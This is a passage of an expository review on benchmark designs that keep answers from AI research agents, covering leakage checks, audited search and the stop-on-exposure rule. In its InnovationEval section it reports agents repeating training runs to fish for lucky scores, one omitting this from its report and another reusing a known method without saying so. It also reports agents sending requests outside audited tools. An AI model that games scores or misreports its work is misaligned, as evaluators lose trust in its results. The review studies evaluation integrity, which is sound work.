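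Tian and colleagues reply in part by accepting several answers. Each direction task has an average of 4.4 acceptable neighbouring directions, and most bottleneck tasks also accept alternatives. This helps an agent that proposed something close to what happened, but not one whose proposal nobody pursued. They also limit the tasks to developments someone could have inferred from the earlier papers, in fields that move fast enough for results to appear within months. They describe this restriction as a boundary of their research question and do not claim that slower fields matter less.

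This is a reasonable defence of ForeSci as a test of predicting how a field will develop. But even as a prediction test, it lacks a simple baseline, such as always choosing the topic that grew fastest before the cutoff, so readers can't tell how much of an agent's score comes from extending existing trends.

The persuasiveness score is a partial alternative, because it is based on ratings by three researchers who did not know what happened later. A separate model learned to imitate their ratings of 1,200 answers and scored the rest. Across 10,000 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.089 with agreement, where 0 means no relationship. Perhaps the raters could not recognise good forecasts, or perhaps agreement with later papers is a poor measure of a proposal's quality. The weaknesses of both measures could also hide a real relationship.

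Expert ratings are not a fixed standard either. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that scientists rated the same idea differently when they judged it again, although the importance they gave to qualities such as clarity stayed stable.

### Citations and awards in Proof of Time

Other outcomes need less interpretation. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the records of three language-technology conferences by date. For most models, the cutoff is January 2025, and the answers come from October and November 2025. Agents work offline with records of earlier papers and predict, for example, which of four new papers will have the most citations or what level of award a paper will receive. In other tasks, they predict which new paper a professor wrote or how well a model scores on a benchmark.

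Ye and colleagues call the test only "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check a citation count, but citations and awards are imperfect measures of an idea's quality. Well-known authors attract more attention, and some important work takes years to have an effect. The citation tasks cover papers that were only months old when the researchers counted their citations.

The stored records helped more on some tasks than on others. At the highest message limit, agents were about 10 percentage points more accurate than models with no tools on the citation tasks, but only about as accurate on awards. On the tasks about professors, the models with no tools scored near zero and the agents scored about two thirds. One of these tasks has five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models with no tools probably failed to give usable answers, so the comparison may exaggerate how much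 the agents learned from the records.

Ye and colleagues also illustrate how a date split can let in later information even when every paper in the collection is old enough. They write in the main text that agents received the citation counts of older papers as of October 2025, nine months after the usual cutoff, but in the appendix they describe records collected at the cutoff. If agents did get the later counts, they could see which authors and topics had recently become popular.

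The award task includes a check for memory leakage, in which the same models also predict awards for papers from before the cutoff. Seven of the eleven models did better on the newer papers, three did worse, and one scored zero on both. This does not rule out leakage, because something other than knowledge of the awards must have affected the scores. Several models were right less than 4% of the time on the older papers, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four levels. Many agent runs ended without an answer because they reached the message limit. Ye and colleagues also note that the two sets of papers may differ in difficulty.

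### News released one day at a time

A single cutoff tests one decision, but forecasters usually revise their views as news arrives, so *FutureSim* moves the cutoff forward during the test. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with 7.12 million stored news articles. Each time the agent chooses to move to the next day, it receives that day's articles and the answers to any questions that have been settled. About 244,000 more articles arrive over the 88 days. The 330 questions, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister, were settled between 1 January and 28 March 2026.

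The researchers used language models to write questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. The date of the source article is not always the date when the answer became known. One draft question was which country's measles status a health body would review alongside that of the United States in April 2026. The official announcement came in January, but GPT-5.5 with web search classified the answer, Mexico, as already clear from reports in November 2025. The researchers used such checks to correct the dates and discard questions that were already settled.

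The articles are copies saved at the time. The agent's computer has no general web access and holds only articles up to the simulated date. The search tool combines keyword search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whose training ended in mid-2025, before the events in the questions. This avoids the ranking problem that Paleka and colleagues suspected in Google. The keyword search could still reflect later news if it uses word frequencies from the whole collection, including articles not yet released, but the effect would probably be small.

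For each question, an agent can name up to five possible answers and give each a probability. The main score adapts the Brier score so that an agent earns 1 for certainty in the right answer, 0 for no answer, and −1 for certainty in a wrong answer. For a question about the Super Bowl, which Seattle won, an agent that gave Seattle 55% and two other teams 25% and 10% would score 0.725.

GPT-5.5 did best, and its most likely answer was correct on about 25% of the questions. With their recommended software, the open-weight models finished with scores below zero, which is worse than making no forecasts. Better software, with structured notes and advice on which forecasts to update, raised their scores. GPT-5.5 was also often overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final choice was wrong, it had given the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%.

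The researchers also changed what GPT-5.5 could read and when it made its forecasts:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| News arrives daily and the agent updates its forecasts | 24.8% |
| No new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| Each question asked separately, one day before the answer is known | 31.2% |

The fall to 17.9% shows that new articles mattered. In ForeSci, where the collection was mostly older research papers, access to it made much less difference. The rise to 31.2% suggests that the agent did not fully use the news during the simulation, perhaps because it had hundreds of questions to follow and tended to keep its earlier forecasts. In the separate condition, replacing the agent's own searches with a single query cut its accuracy by about half.

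Agents also struggled to recover from a bad start. When five models began with the weakest model's forecasts, none got its score above zero by the end, even though they were told their forecasts were scoring badly.

The questions are already too old for some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which could have learned every answer in training. The researchers plan to update the questions and the articles as new models appear.

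### Looking for a jump at the knowledge cutoff

Dated questions also make it possible to compare a model's results before and after its knowledge cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that a better score on questions resolved before the cutoff is a misleading sign of memory leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so none of the answers should have been in the training data. Four models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions.

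The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, so it can forecast an event one month after the cutoff better than one ten months after. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency. Recency and leakage both make older questions look easier, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of forecasts and outcomes can separate the two without further information or assumptions.

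Their main solution is to look for a sudden change at the cutoff:

jump = average error just after the cutoff − average error just before it

This method assumes that honest forecasting ability changes gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.15 on questions resolved just before its cutoff and 0.20 on those resolved just after. If the questions are equally difficult, a few days' difference in recency cannot explain the gap, so the estimated leakage is 0.05. This estimate applies only near the cutoff. Estimating leakage over a longer period requires either extending the error trend back or finding a second model with no leakage and a similar recency effect.

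To test the method, Zhang and Stadie gave two copies of a Qwen model additional training, one on documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed. The jump was 0.052 for the copy that saw the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The method therefore detected the leak but overestimated its effect, since the planted outcomes had improved scores on the affected questions by an average of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy that saw them learned to favour "no", which worsened its forecasts on later questions and made the jump larger.

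Among recent models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. Compared with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known, it had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). But when it was compared with two models from other developers, the jump was only 0.034 and not statistically significant. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6 also had no significant jump at their own cutoffs in that second comparison. It could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so smaller leaks remain possible.

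The result for GPT-5.5 does not undermine its lead in FutureSim, where all the questions were settled after December. But 122 of the 330 questions were settled in January, so an error of a few weeks in the stated cutoff would matter. Zhang and Stadie found that their results mostly fitted a December cutoff, which is somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.5 also made the best forecasts on the first day of the simulation, and recent training data may have contributed to that even without a leak.

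An evaluator cannot use ForeSci's tasks to run the same check on the models Tian and colleagues tested, because all the forecast periods begin after those models' stated cutoffs. The evaluator would have to add tasks with earlier dates, including enough close to each cutoff to tell a jump from a gradual change. Daily news can provide such tasks more easily than research trends that take months to appear.

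## Results that were never published: Science Prediction Universe and tests of AI research

An agent cannot find an unpublished result by searching, and a model cannot have learned it in training, so evaluators can leave the whole web open without revealing the answer. BioStudyBench had to restrict the agents' tools because its studies, though new to the models, were already online. Evaluators who use unpublished results instead have trouble getting enough of them.

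Scientists have long tested prediction methods against unpublished results. In CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, the organisers withhold newly measured structures until the teams have submitted their predictions. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test research agents in a similar way, using laboratory experiments.

### Ranking experiments by their outcome

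In each task, the agent reads a description of several experiments and ranks them from lowest to highest by a measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. Of the 116 tasks, 100 are public and come from 85 papers that *Nature* and related journals published between January 2025 and August 2026. The other 16 are private, and experts designed them from unpublished experiments that the researchers had carried out with partner laboratories. The agent has eight hours per task, a computer with a graphics processor, and access to the web.

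The score is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* experiments with no ties,

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an experiment's submitted rank and its true rank. Suppose reactions A, B, C and D have yields of 20%, 35%, 50% and 80%, and the agent submits the order A, C, B, D. B and C are each one place out, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. If the agent had swapped A and D instead, each would be three places out, and the score would be 1 − 108/60 = −0.80. A perfect ranking scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

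A random guess scores at least 0.80 on four experiments one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders score that high. Tu and colleagues therefore calculate a chance threshold for each task by drawing 4,000 random rankings and taking the score at the 95th percentile. With four experiments, the threshold is 0.80, and only the perfect order beats it.

Tasks with more experiments have lower thresholds, because a long random ranking rarely scores far from zero. The threshold is 0.47 for a task with 13 copper-catalysed reactions that differ only in one additive, and about 0.10 for one with 271 hydrogel recipes. On the copper task, GPT-6 Astra worked for 6.6 hours, revised its ranking twice and scored 0.75.

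### Rules for the published tasks

The answers to the public tasks are in journals, so Tu and colleagues need other ways to hold them out. They give the experiments neutral labels, describe them all with one template, shuffle their order, and do not tell the agent which paper they come from. An agent that submitted the experiments in the order presented would average 0.03, so the order does not help it predict the results. But the description has to name the actual molecules and conditions to give the agent something to predict, and these details can identify the paper. In 42 runs, the agent's report showed that it had recognised the study.

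The measured values stay in a separate container, an isolated software environment with no network connection. After the agent stops, the grader in that container reads the agent's ranking and none of its other output. The agent therefore cannot find the answer in leftover files or improve its score by writing a persuasive report.

The agent may search the web, but the instructions forbid it to use the source paper, its data, or any results from the same type of experiment, whether it finds them online or remembers them. This is stricter than ordinary research, where a chemist would usually start from the yields of similar reactions. All searches and downloads must go through audited tools, which record the agent's requests but do not block any, so they work more like PaperBench's log search than SciConBench's filter.

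If a permitted search returns a prohibited result, the agent must immediately stop searching and predicting. It must also record which step and source exposed the result, without repeating the result. Tu and colleagues call this the stop-on-exposure rule. It covers cases that a blocklist cannot, where the agent reads the answer before anyone knows the page contains it.

The rule depends on the agent's cooperation, as Gao and Xiao's instructions did in the finance study, but Tu and colleagues kept complete logs and searched them. In almost a quarter of runs, the agent sent at least one request outside the audited tools, most often to download software.

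Obeying the rule can also lower an agent's score. An agent that stops early submits whatever ranking it has, or sometimes the order in which it received the experiments. GPT-6.1 Sol submitted that order in 11 runs, though not every such run recorded a stop. Without those runs, its average would have been 0.348 instead of 0.308. An agent that read the answer and carried on would lose no points, because Tu and colleagues do not change the score of an exposed run. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues set the scores of rule-breaking runs to zero. Rerunning a stopped task with the offending page blocked would be fairer to agents that follow the rule.

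### Runs that saw the source paper's name

Tu and colleagues checked for leaks by searching all the tools' output for the source paper's title, its identifiers, and those of any preprint. The search flagged 110 of the 1,300 public runs. A flag means only that the paper's title or an identifier appeared somewhere, for example in a list of search results, so the agent may not have opened the paper.

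After adjusting for the task and the model, flagged runs scored 0.053 higher on average than unflagged ones. The evidence for any advantage is weak. The 95% confidence interval, 0.001 to 0.112, just excludes zero, and in a second test that shuffled the flags at random, a gap that large appeared about 9% of the time (P = 0.094). Much of the gap comes from Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.203 higher in its eight flagged runs, and Doubao, which scored 0.128 higher in its 23. Flagged runs did worse than unflagged ones for five of the thirteen configurations.

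Even if the advantage is real, it adds only about 0.005 to the overall average, because flagged runs make up about 9% of the scored runs and gain 0.053 each on average. As on BrowseComp, though, a small average gain could come from a few large leaks. If a tenth of the flagged runs had read the answer and gained 0.5 each, the average gain across flagged runs would be only 0.05. The scan would also miss a news story that reported the result without naming the paper. Any leaks of that kind would be among the unflagged runs, which would shrink the gap between flagged and unflagged scores.

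The agents' rankings suggest that copying was not common. Two configurations' rankings of the same task had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. If the agents had copied the published results, their rankings would have agreed with the measurements too. Instead, the agents seem to share wrong assumptions, for example that an outcome rises or falls steadily with temperature or concentration.

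Memory leakage is harder to rule out. The rules require the agent to disclose in its report any results it recalled, and it disclosed some in 42% of the scored runs. These runs did not score detectably higher, but Qian and colleagues' tests give little reason to trust models' reports of what they know. Claude Opus 5.5 has a June 2026 cutoff, so it could have trained on many of the source papers.

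### Public and private scores

Tu and colleagues tested twelve models in thirteen configurations, because GPT-6 Astra ran at two levels of effort. Each configuration attempted each task once. The public scores in this table are adjusted for missing tasks, on the assumption that a configuration's lead over the others would have been the same on the tasks it missed.

| Configuration | Public tasks scored | Public score | Private tasks scored | Private score |
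|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 3 | 0.420 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 12 | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 14 | 0.405 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 | 2 | 0.214 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 12 | 0.322 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.393 | 11 | 0.391 |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 100 | 0.315 | 16 | 0.320 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.308 | 11 | 0.346 |
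| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 95 | 0.296 | 15 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 16 | 0.324 |
| HY4-Preview | 100 | 0.245 | 16 | 0.360 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98 | 0.239 | 16 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 15 | 0.392 |

On the public tasks, the best score was 0.478. The configurations beat the chance threshold on 34% to 52% of their tasks, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, while a random ranking would get 50% right. Extra effort didn't help. GPT-6 Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort but scored 0.022 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

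On the private tasks, twelve of the thirteen configurations did significantly better than random ranking. This is the study's best evidence that agents can predict experimental results to some extent without having seen them.

The difference between the public and private scores is not a reliable measure of leakage, even if the private score is treated as leak-free. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort scored 0.134 lower on the private tasks, which is what leakage on the public tasks would produce. But Qwen3.8-Max scored 0.165 higher on the private tasks, which leakage on the public tasks cannot explain, and four other configurations also did better on them.

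The two sets contain different experiments. Half of the private tasks concern nanobodies (small antibodies) that bind to the coronavirus. These eight tasks cover only four groups of nanobodies, each ranked once by binding and once by how much protein the cells produced. The other private tasks come from three series of experiments. Success on the private tasks is weak evidence of ability in laboratory work generally, and an agent that knows a lot about nanobodies will do well.

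The private averages are also imprecise because there are so few tasks. For the eleven configurations scored on at least nine tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.28 to 0.49 wide, and no two configurations differ detectably.

Anthropic's safety filter for biological risk stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 56 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 69, and the two models completed only five private runs between them. Blocks for biological risk also ended runs by both GPT-6 Astra configurations on the same four nanobody tasks, so the private averages for GPT-6 Astra cover a different set of tasks from DeepSeek's.

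How refusals are counted can greatly change the models' ranking. Tu and colleagues leave them out of the averages. If refusals were instead scored by the grader's default rule, which gives −1 to a run with no valid ranking, Opus 5.5 would fall from first place on the public tasks to second from last, at −0.329.

The last difference is in how Tu and colleagues chose the tasks. They picked 71 of the public tasks partly by difficulty, judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs, but used no model scores to choose the private experiments. Because they wanted tasks of "informative difficulty", the selection could have raised or lowered Astra's public score, and it may not have affected other models equally.

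### Unpublished but easy to predict

In one private task, chemists dissolved the same lithium salt in ten solvents and measured how well each solution conducted electricity. All thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95. Nobody had published these measurements, but the salt is standard in lithium-ion batteries, so other chemists have probably measured similar solutions, or at least the solvent properties that largely determine how the solutions rank. Keeping a new measurement secret does little to hold out the answer if the measurement adds no new knowledge.

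The same series of experiments also measured the range of voltages over which each solution stays stable. Scores on this task ran from −0.55 to 0.07, and most agents' rankings were closer to the reverse of the true order than to the true order itself. Claude Fable 5.1 completed only these two tasks. It scored about 0.95 on the first and −0.52 on this one, so it averaged 0.214 and was the only configuration that did not clearly beat random ranking.

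The conductivity task raises the private average by roughly 0.04 to 0.06 for each of the other configurations with at least nine tasks. A no-tools run of the private tasks, like BioStudyBench's control, would show how many a model can answer from general knowledge.

### Rediscovering a training method

In AI research, a computer can score held-out results without a laboratory. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The evaluators compared the agents' methods with SDPO, a method recently invented by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

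The human method was already public, so Epoch AI held it out by denying the agents internet access and mainly using two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had not seen the paper in training. This is less certain for Fable 5, because the paper appeared in January 2026, the same month as the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but its poor result suggests that it did not know the method.

Each agent could use 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The score is the share of the human method's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

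share of gain = (agent's method − baseline) / (human method − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50, the human method 60 and the agent's method 51.5, the share would be 15%. Any method that improves the model as much as SDPO would score 100%, so an agent can do well without rediscovering SDPO. This avoids a problem in ForeSci and BioStudyBench, where an agent can lose points for a sound answer that differs from the published one.

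GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that the rules did not allow, the figure was 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

People had to check the results by hand. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its repeats in its report. Hiding the answer prevents an agent from copying it, but not from inflating its score in other ways.

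Before Epoch AI had finished the write-up, developers released newer models that had already learned the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments. Within a year of the paper's publication, the test was no longer valid for the strongest models.

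These runs are still useful as a control. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and no model that knew the method matched the original result. Sol and Fable 5 may therefore have scored low partly because they struggled to make a method work, not only because they struggled to invent one. The test would be easier to interpret as a measure of invention if a model that knew the method could reach 100%.

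### Two papers judged by their own authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used research that was still unpublished. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data has changed.

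The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could read anything on the open web because the authors' findings were not there. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a clearer rewrite.

The authors scored the papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), as they would for the conference. The personality paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, but they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too early. After a few detectors failed, one agent concluded that no detector of that type could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A second run of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent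 software, had many of the same problems.

This way of scoring needs no reference answer. The authors could in principle accept a finding different from their own, and they knew the subject far better than most conference reviewers would. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, they had spent months on a competing approach, and several of them are co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues discuss these biases and add that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon lead to runaway progress.

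Bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, raised many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance. But a reviewer that rejects everything would do the same, and one outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts. A stronger check would have other experts judge the agents' papers and the human papers without knowing which were which, which would also show how often the human papers were rejected. Kirgis and colleagues cite a NeurIPS experiment suggesting that a different committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

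The questions may have hinted at promising approaches, which their authors were meant to avoid. The background to the detector question lists four special features of these models and warns that a detector which ignores them is "leaving signal on the table". Both authors later noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. The agents may have shown good judgement, or their ideas may partly reflect the background they had read.

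### The costs of secrecy

Because the answers were not yet public, Kirgis and colleagues could give their agents the same literature that a human researcher would use, without guessing which pages to block. But this approach requires researchers who will share their results before publication, and experts with time to turn those results into tasks or review the answers. The tests are therefore small. Science Prediction Universe has 16 private tasks, Kirgis and colleagues have two, and InnovationEval has one, even though its answer was public.

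Two failures in two attempts rule out very little. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail both tasks one time in four, and one that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail both 5% of the time. The detailed reviews are more informative because they show how far the papers were from acceptance, but they cannot show how agents would do on other kinds of questions.

Small numbers also limit *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested how well models design and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran every experiment so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. The test measured how much less computing a model needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This does not contradict Kirgis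 and colleagues, who tested an older model on open-ended questions, whereas *TasteVal* uses fixed problems and scores each attempt numerically.

Sherburn does not release the eight tasks, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks represent current AI research, as *TasteVal* claims, or whether their scoring is fair. The private tasks in Science Prediction Universe have the same drawback. Anyone can check BioStudyBench's task on hospital spending against Dey's published paper, but only people inside the project can check whether a private nanobody task leaves out an important detail, or whether two neighbouring experiments differ by more than measurement error. Tu and colleagues report that the laboratories repeated their measurements, but readers have to take the results on trust. An outside auditor with access to the tasks could reduce this problem.

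Secrecy also ends when the researchers publish. The personality paper became public soon after Kirgis and colleagues finished their experiments, so an agent with open search could now find it. The team could then release the agent's paper and logs for that question, but they still withhold them for the detector question, whose paper is not yet public. The researchers who own the results want to publish them, and delaying publication to keep a test usable would hold back the research.

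Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new results. Tu and colleagues plan to add private tasks, and to retire public ones if they find that models have learned the answers. The team behind the shadow evaluations says in its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it plans to repeat them regularly. Each round will use different questions, so a higher score could mean either that the agents have improved or that the new questions are easier. Running an older model on the new questions as well would help distinguish between these explanations, if its developer still offers it.

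## How the designs compare, and what restriction costs in realism

Each design keeps the answer from the agent in a different way, and each takes away something that a working researcher would have.

| Test | What the agent may read | Source of the reference answer | Protection against memory leakage | Check on the barrier | What a working researcher would also have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | The web, except listed copies of the code | A grading scheme written with the papers' authors | Papers too recent for the 2025 models | Log search for listed addresses | Other people's code for the paper |
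| First Proof, as used by Zhao and colleagues | Pages that a person has approved | Mathematicians' verdicts on the proofs | Problems later than stated cutoffs | A person read every page first | Discussion of the problem |
| Gao and Xiao's finance reanalysis | The web, except critiques and replications | The published estimates | An instruction in the prompt | None reported | Earlier critiques |
| SciConBench, by Jung and colleagues | Web pages that pass a filter | Conclusions of Cochrane reviews | Reviews later than stated cutoffs, and some no-tools runs | Hand check of 150 outputs | Cochrane reviews, including those on other questions |
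| BioStudyBench, by Li and colleagues | Older papers and public data | Findings of new medical studies | Studies later than stated cutoffs, and a no-data run | Audit of dates in the logs | General web search |
| TimeSPEC | Date-limited live search | Outcomes of past events | A check on the dates of claims | Measure of reliance on later facts | Older evidence that the check removes by mistake |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 stored documents | BrowseComp's answers | None | Students verified the evidence | The rest of the web |
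| ForeSci, by Tian and colleagues | Stored papers from before the cutoff | Later papers | Models with earlier stated cutoffs | Search of 5,000 answers for later names | Anything outside the stored papers |
| *FutureSim* | Stored news up to the simulated day | Later news | Events later than stated cutoffs | Check of when each answer became known | Live data and expert analysis |
| Science Prediction Universe, by Tu and colleagues | The whole web, with some results off limits | Laboratory measurements | 16 unpublished tasks | Scan for the source paper's name | Results of similar experiments |
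| Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations | The whole web | None (authors of unpublished papers act as reviewers) | Unpublished findings | Nothing to block | More than six days to work |

Only two of these teams report having people read the output of the agents' search tools to look for leaks. Most of the others searched for names, addresses or dates, and could have missed a paraphrase of the answer.

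Many other benchmarks have fewer controls. Li and colleagues compared eight benchmarks for data analysis and scientific synthesis, including their own, and found that only two restrict search by date. Theirs is the only one that runs every task without data, although three others do so in part.

### The dispute over realism

Researchers start from existing reviews, follow citations to newer papers and search a web that changes daily. A test that removes these resources may understate how useful an agent would be in practice. *WebRetriever* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, similarly criticizes tests on stored pages for struggling to capture how agents explore and cope with change. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) says that live tests capture the complexity and variety of real websites.

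*LiveWeb-IE* (2026) measured how well results on stored pages carry over to the live web. It tested systems that extract facts from web pages, first on snapshots from the early 2010s and then on the same pages in November 2025, using only pages where the correct answer had not changed. With GPT-4o, scores fell by an average of about 15% for methods that rely on a page's code and by about 8% for another system, VGS. But the test covered only 100 pages, the snapshots were more than a decade old, and extracting a fact is much simpler than research. When Xie and colleagues had two research agents repeat tasks on the live web, overall scores barely changed.

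The opposing argument is that when an agent has open access, its score doesn't show whether it found the answer or worked it out. Pang and colleagues accept that reading benchmark material may be fine in everyday use, but say that it makes an evaluation invalid. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds practical objections to testing on the live web. The correct answer can change while the test is in use, page updates make results hard to reproduce, and sites increasingly block automated visitors. *FutureSim* describes live deployment as the most realistic test of an agent, but also as slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly.

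These arguments don't distinguish between hiding the answer and freezing the web, which an evaluator can do separately. SciConBench hides Cochrane reviews but leaves the rest of the web live, so the objection that stored pages go out of date doesn't apply to it. BrowseComp-Plus freezes the documents but leaves the answers in them, because the task is to find those documents. The objection that researchers need existing reviews therefore doesn't apply to it.

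Whether hiding the answer makes a test less realistic depends on the user's question. A doctor whose question already has a good review wants the agent to find it, so the open score is the relevant one. If no review exists, the agent has to work from individual studies. The restricted score is closer to that situation, and an open score from a test in which every question has a published review will greatly overstate how well the agent would do.

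It is still probably too low, because restrictions also remove useful material, such as Cochrane reviews of similar treatments. SciConBench's filter affected 50% to 82% of Google searches, depending on the agent.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from using one name for several measurements. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both used the same search software, documents and limits, the result compares the models under those conditions. If each developer built its own software around its model, the result compares two complete systems, and the better score may have little to do with the model. A third kind of test runs one model or system under several planned conditions to measure how stable its performance is.

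They respond to the complaint that controlled environments are unrealistic by arguing that a comparison of models needs matched conditions, but not necessarily frozen ones. Researchers can also control a comparison by repeating runs on the live web and pairing them so that each model faces similar conditions. A comparison of complete systems can keep the live web as long as every system has the same tasks, access rules and budget. They regard controlled and live tests as complementary.

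This is a sensible way to establish what a score describes, but it does not settle the argument about leakage, because two models can face identical conditions and both copy the answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that contamination is a separate problem, which their framework does not solve.

### What comparisons between conditions can show

Running the same tasks with no tools, restricted search and open search is more informative than any single score. The gain from no tools to restricted search estimates how much the agent benefits from the evidence it is allowed to read.

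*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar subtraction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents and gives them to a model along with the question. It counts accuracy without documents as leakage. The further gain when the model receives exactly the right documents is the most that retrieval could contribute. On existing benchmarks, three models answered 31% to 78% of the questions correctly without documents. Where that figure is high, even good search can improve the score only a little.

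The gain from restricted search is a net effect, because searching can also lower a score, as it did for two of the three models that SciConBench tested in all three conditions. Any leak that the filter misses counts as permitted evidence. A model can also combine memory and search to reach a leaked answer. Jung and colleagues had to close such a route because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used a memorised identifier to fetch a review from a database. A no-tools run might not reveal this problem, because a model can remember where an answer is without remembering the answer.

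Some runs provide no evidence about search because the agent never searches. In Science Prediction Universe, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never used the audited tools for searching or fetching pages in 17% of its scored public runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for every task, whether the agent used the tool under test and whether an agent without that tool could reach the same material another way.

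Evaluators sometimes compare only open search with no tools, so the difference in scores combines the value of evidence with the effect of leaks. This matters little if leaks are rare. When Wang and colleagues turned off web search, Tongyi Deep Research's accuracy on MedXpertQA fell from 40.6% to 28.5%. The agent had found explicit answers for under 1% of the questions, so the detected leaks can explain at most about one of those 12 points. On MedMCQA, accuracy fell by 15 points, but the agent had found answers for 24% of the questions, so leaks could in principle explain the entire drop.

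Comparing open with restricted search also combines two effects, because the filter removes legitimate evidence along with the leaks. A fourth condition could help separate them. Whenever the filter would block a page, the software lets that page through and instead removes a harmless one from the same tool and a similar position in the results. The agent loses about as much material as under the restriction, but the leaks remain.

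This condition is a proposal, but it borrows the placebo from medical trials, and at least one study of search methods has also used one. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tested whether attaching a document's headings to each passage makes the passage easier to find. Its placebo was headings from other documents, matched to the real ones in format and length. If the real headings help more than the placebo, the benefit must come from their content and not just from the extra text.

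The following scores are invented to show how the four conditions would work.

| Condition | Correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| No tools | 30% |
| Restricted search | 40% |
| Open search with harmless pages removed | 70% |
| Open search | 75% |

In this example, permitted evidence adds 10 points, and opening the web adds another 35. Removing harmless pages lowers the score by 5 points, so leakage seems to account for the remaining 30.

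That calculation understates how much losing evidence lowers accuracy, because in the fourth condition the agent can still find the answer, and an agent that reads it hardly needs the missing pages. Suppose the agent finds the answer to half of the questions and gets all of those right in both open conditions. The 5-point loss then comes entirely from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by 10 points, from 50% to 40%. If the two halves are equally hard, losing the same evidence would lower accuracy by 10 points across the whole test once the leaks were gone. Lost evidence would then account for 10 points of the 35-point gap, and leakage for the other 25.

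An evaluator could avoid this correction by removing more harmless pages from the restricted condition and measuring how much further the score falls. The agent could not reach the answer in either run, so the answer could not mask the effect of the missing pages.

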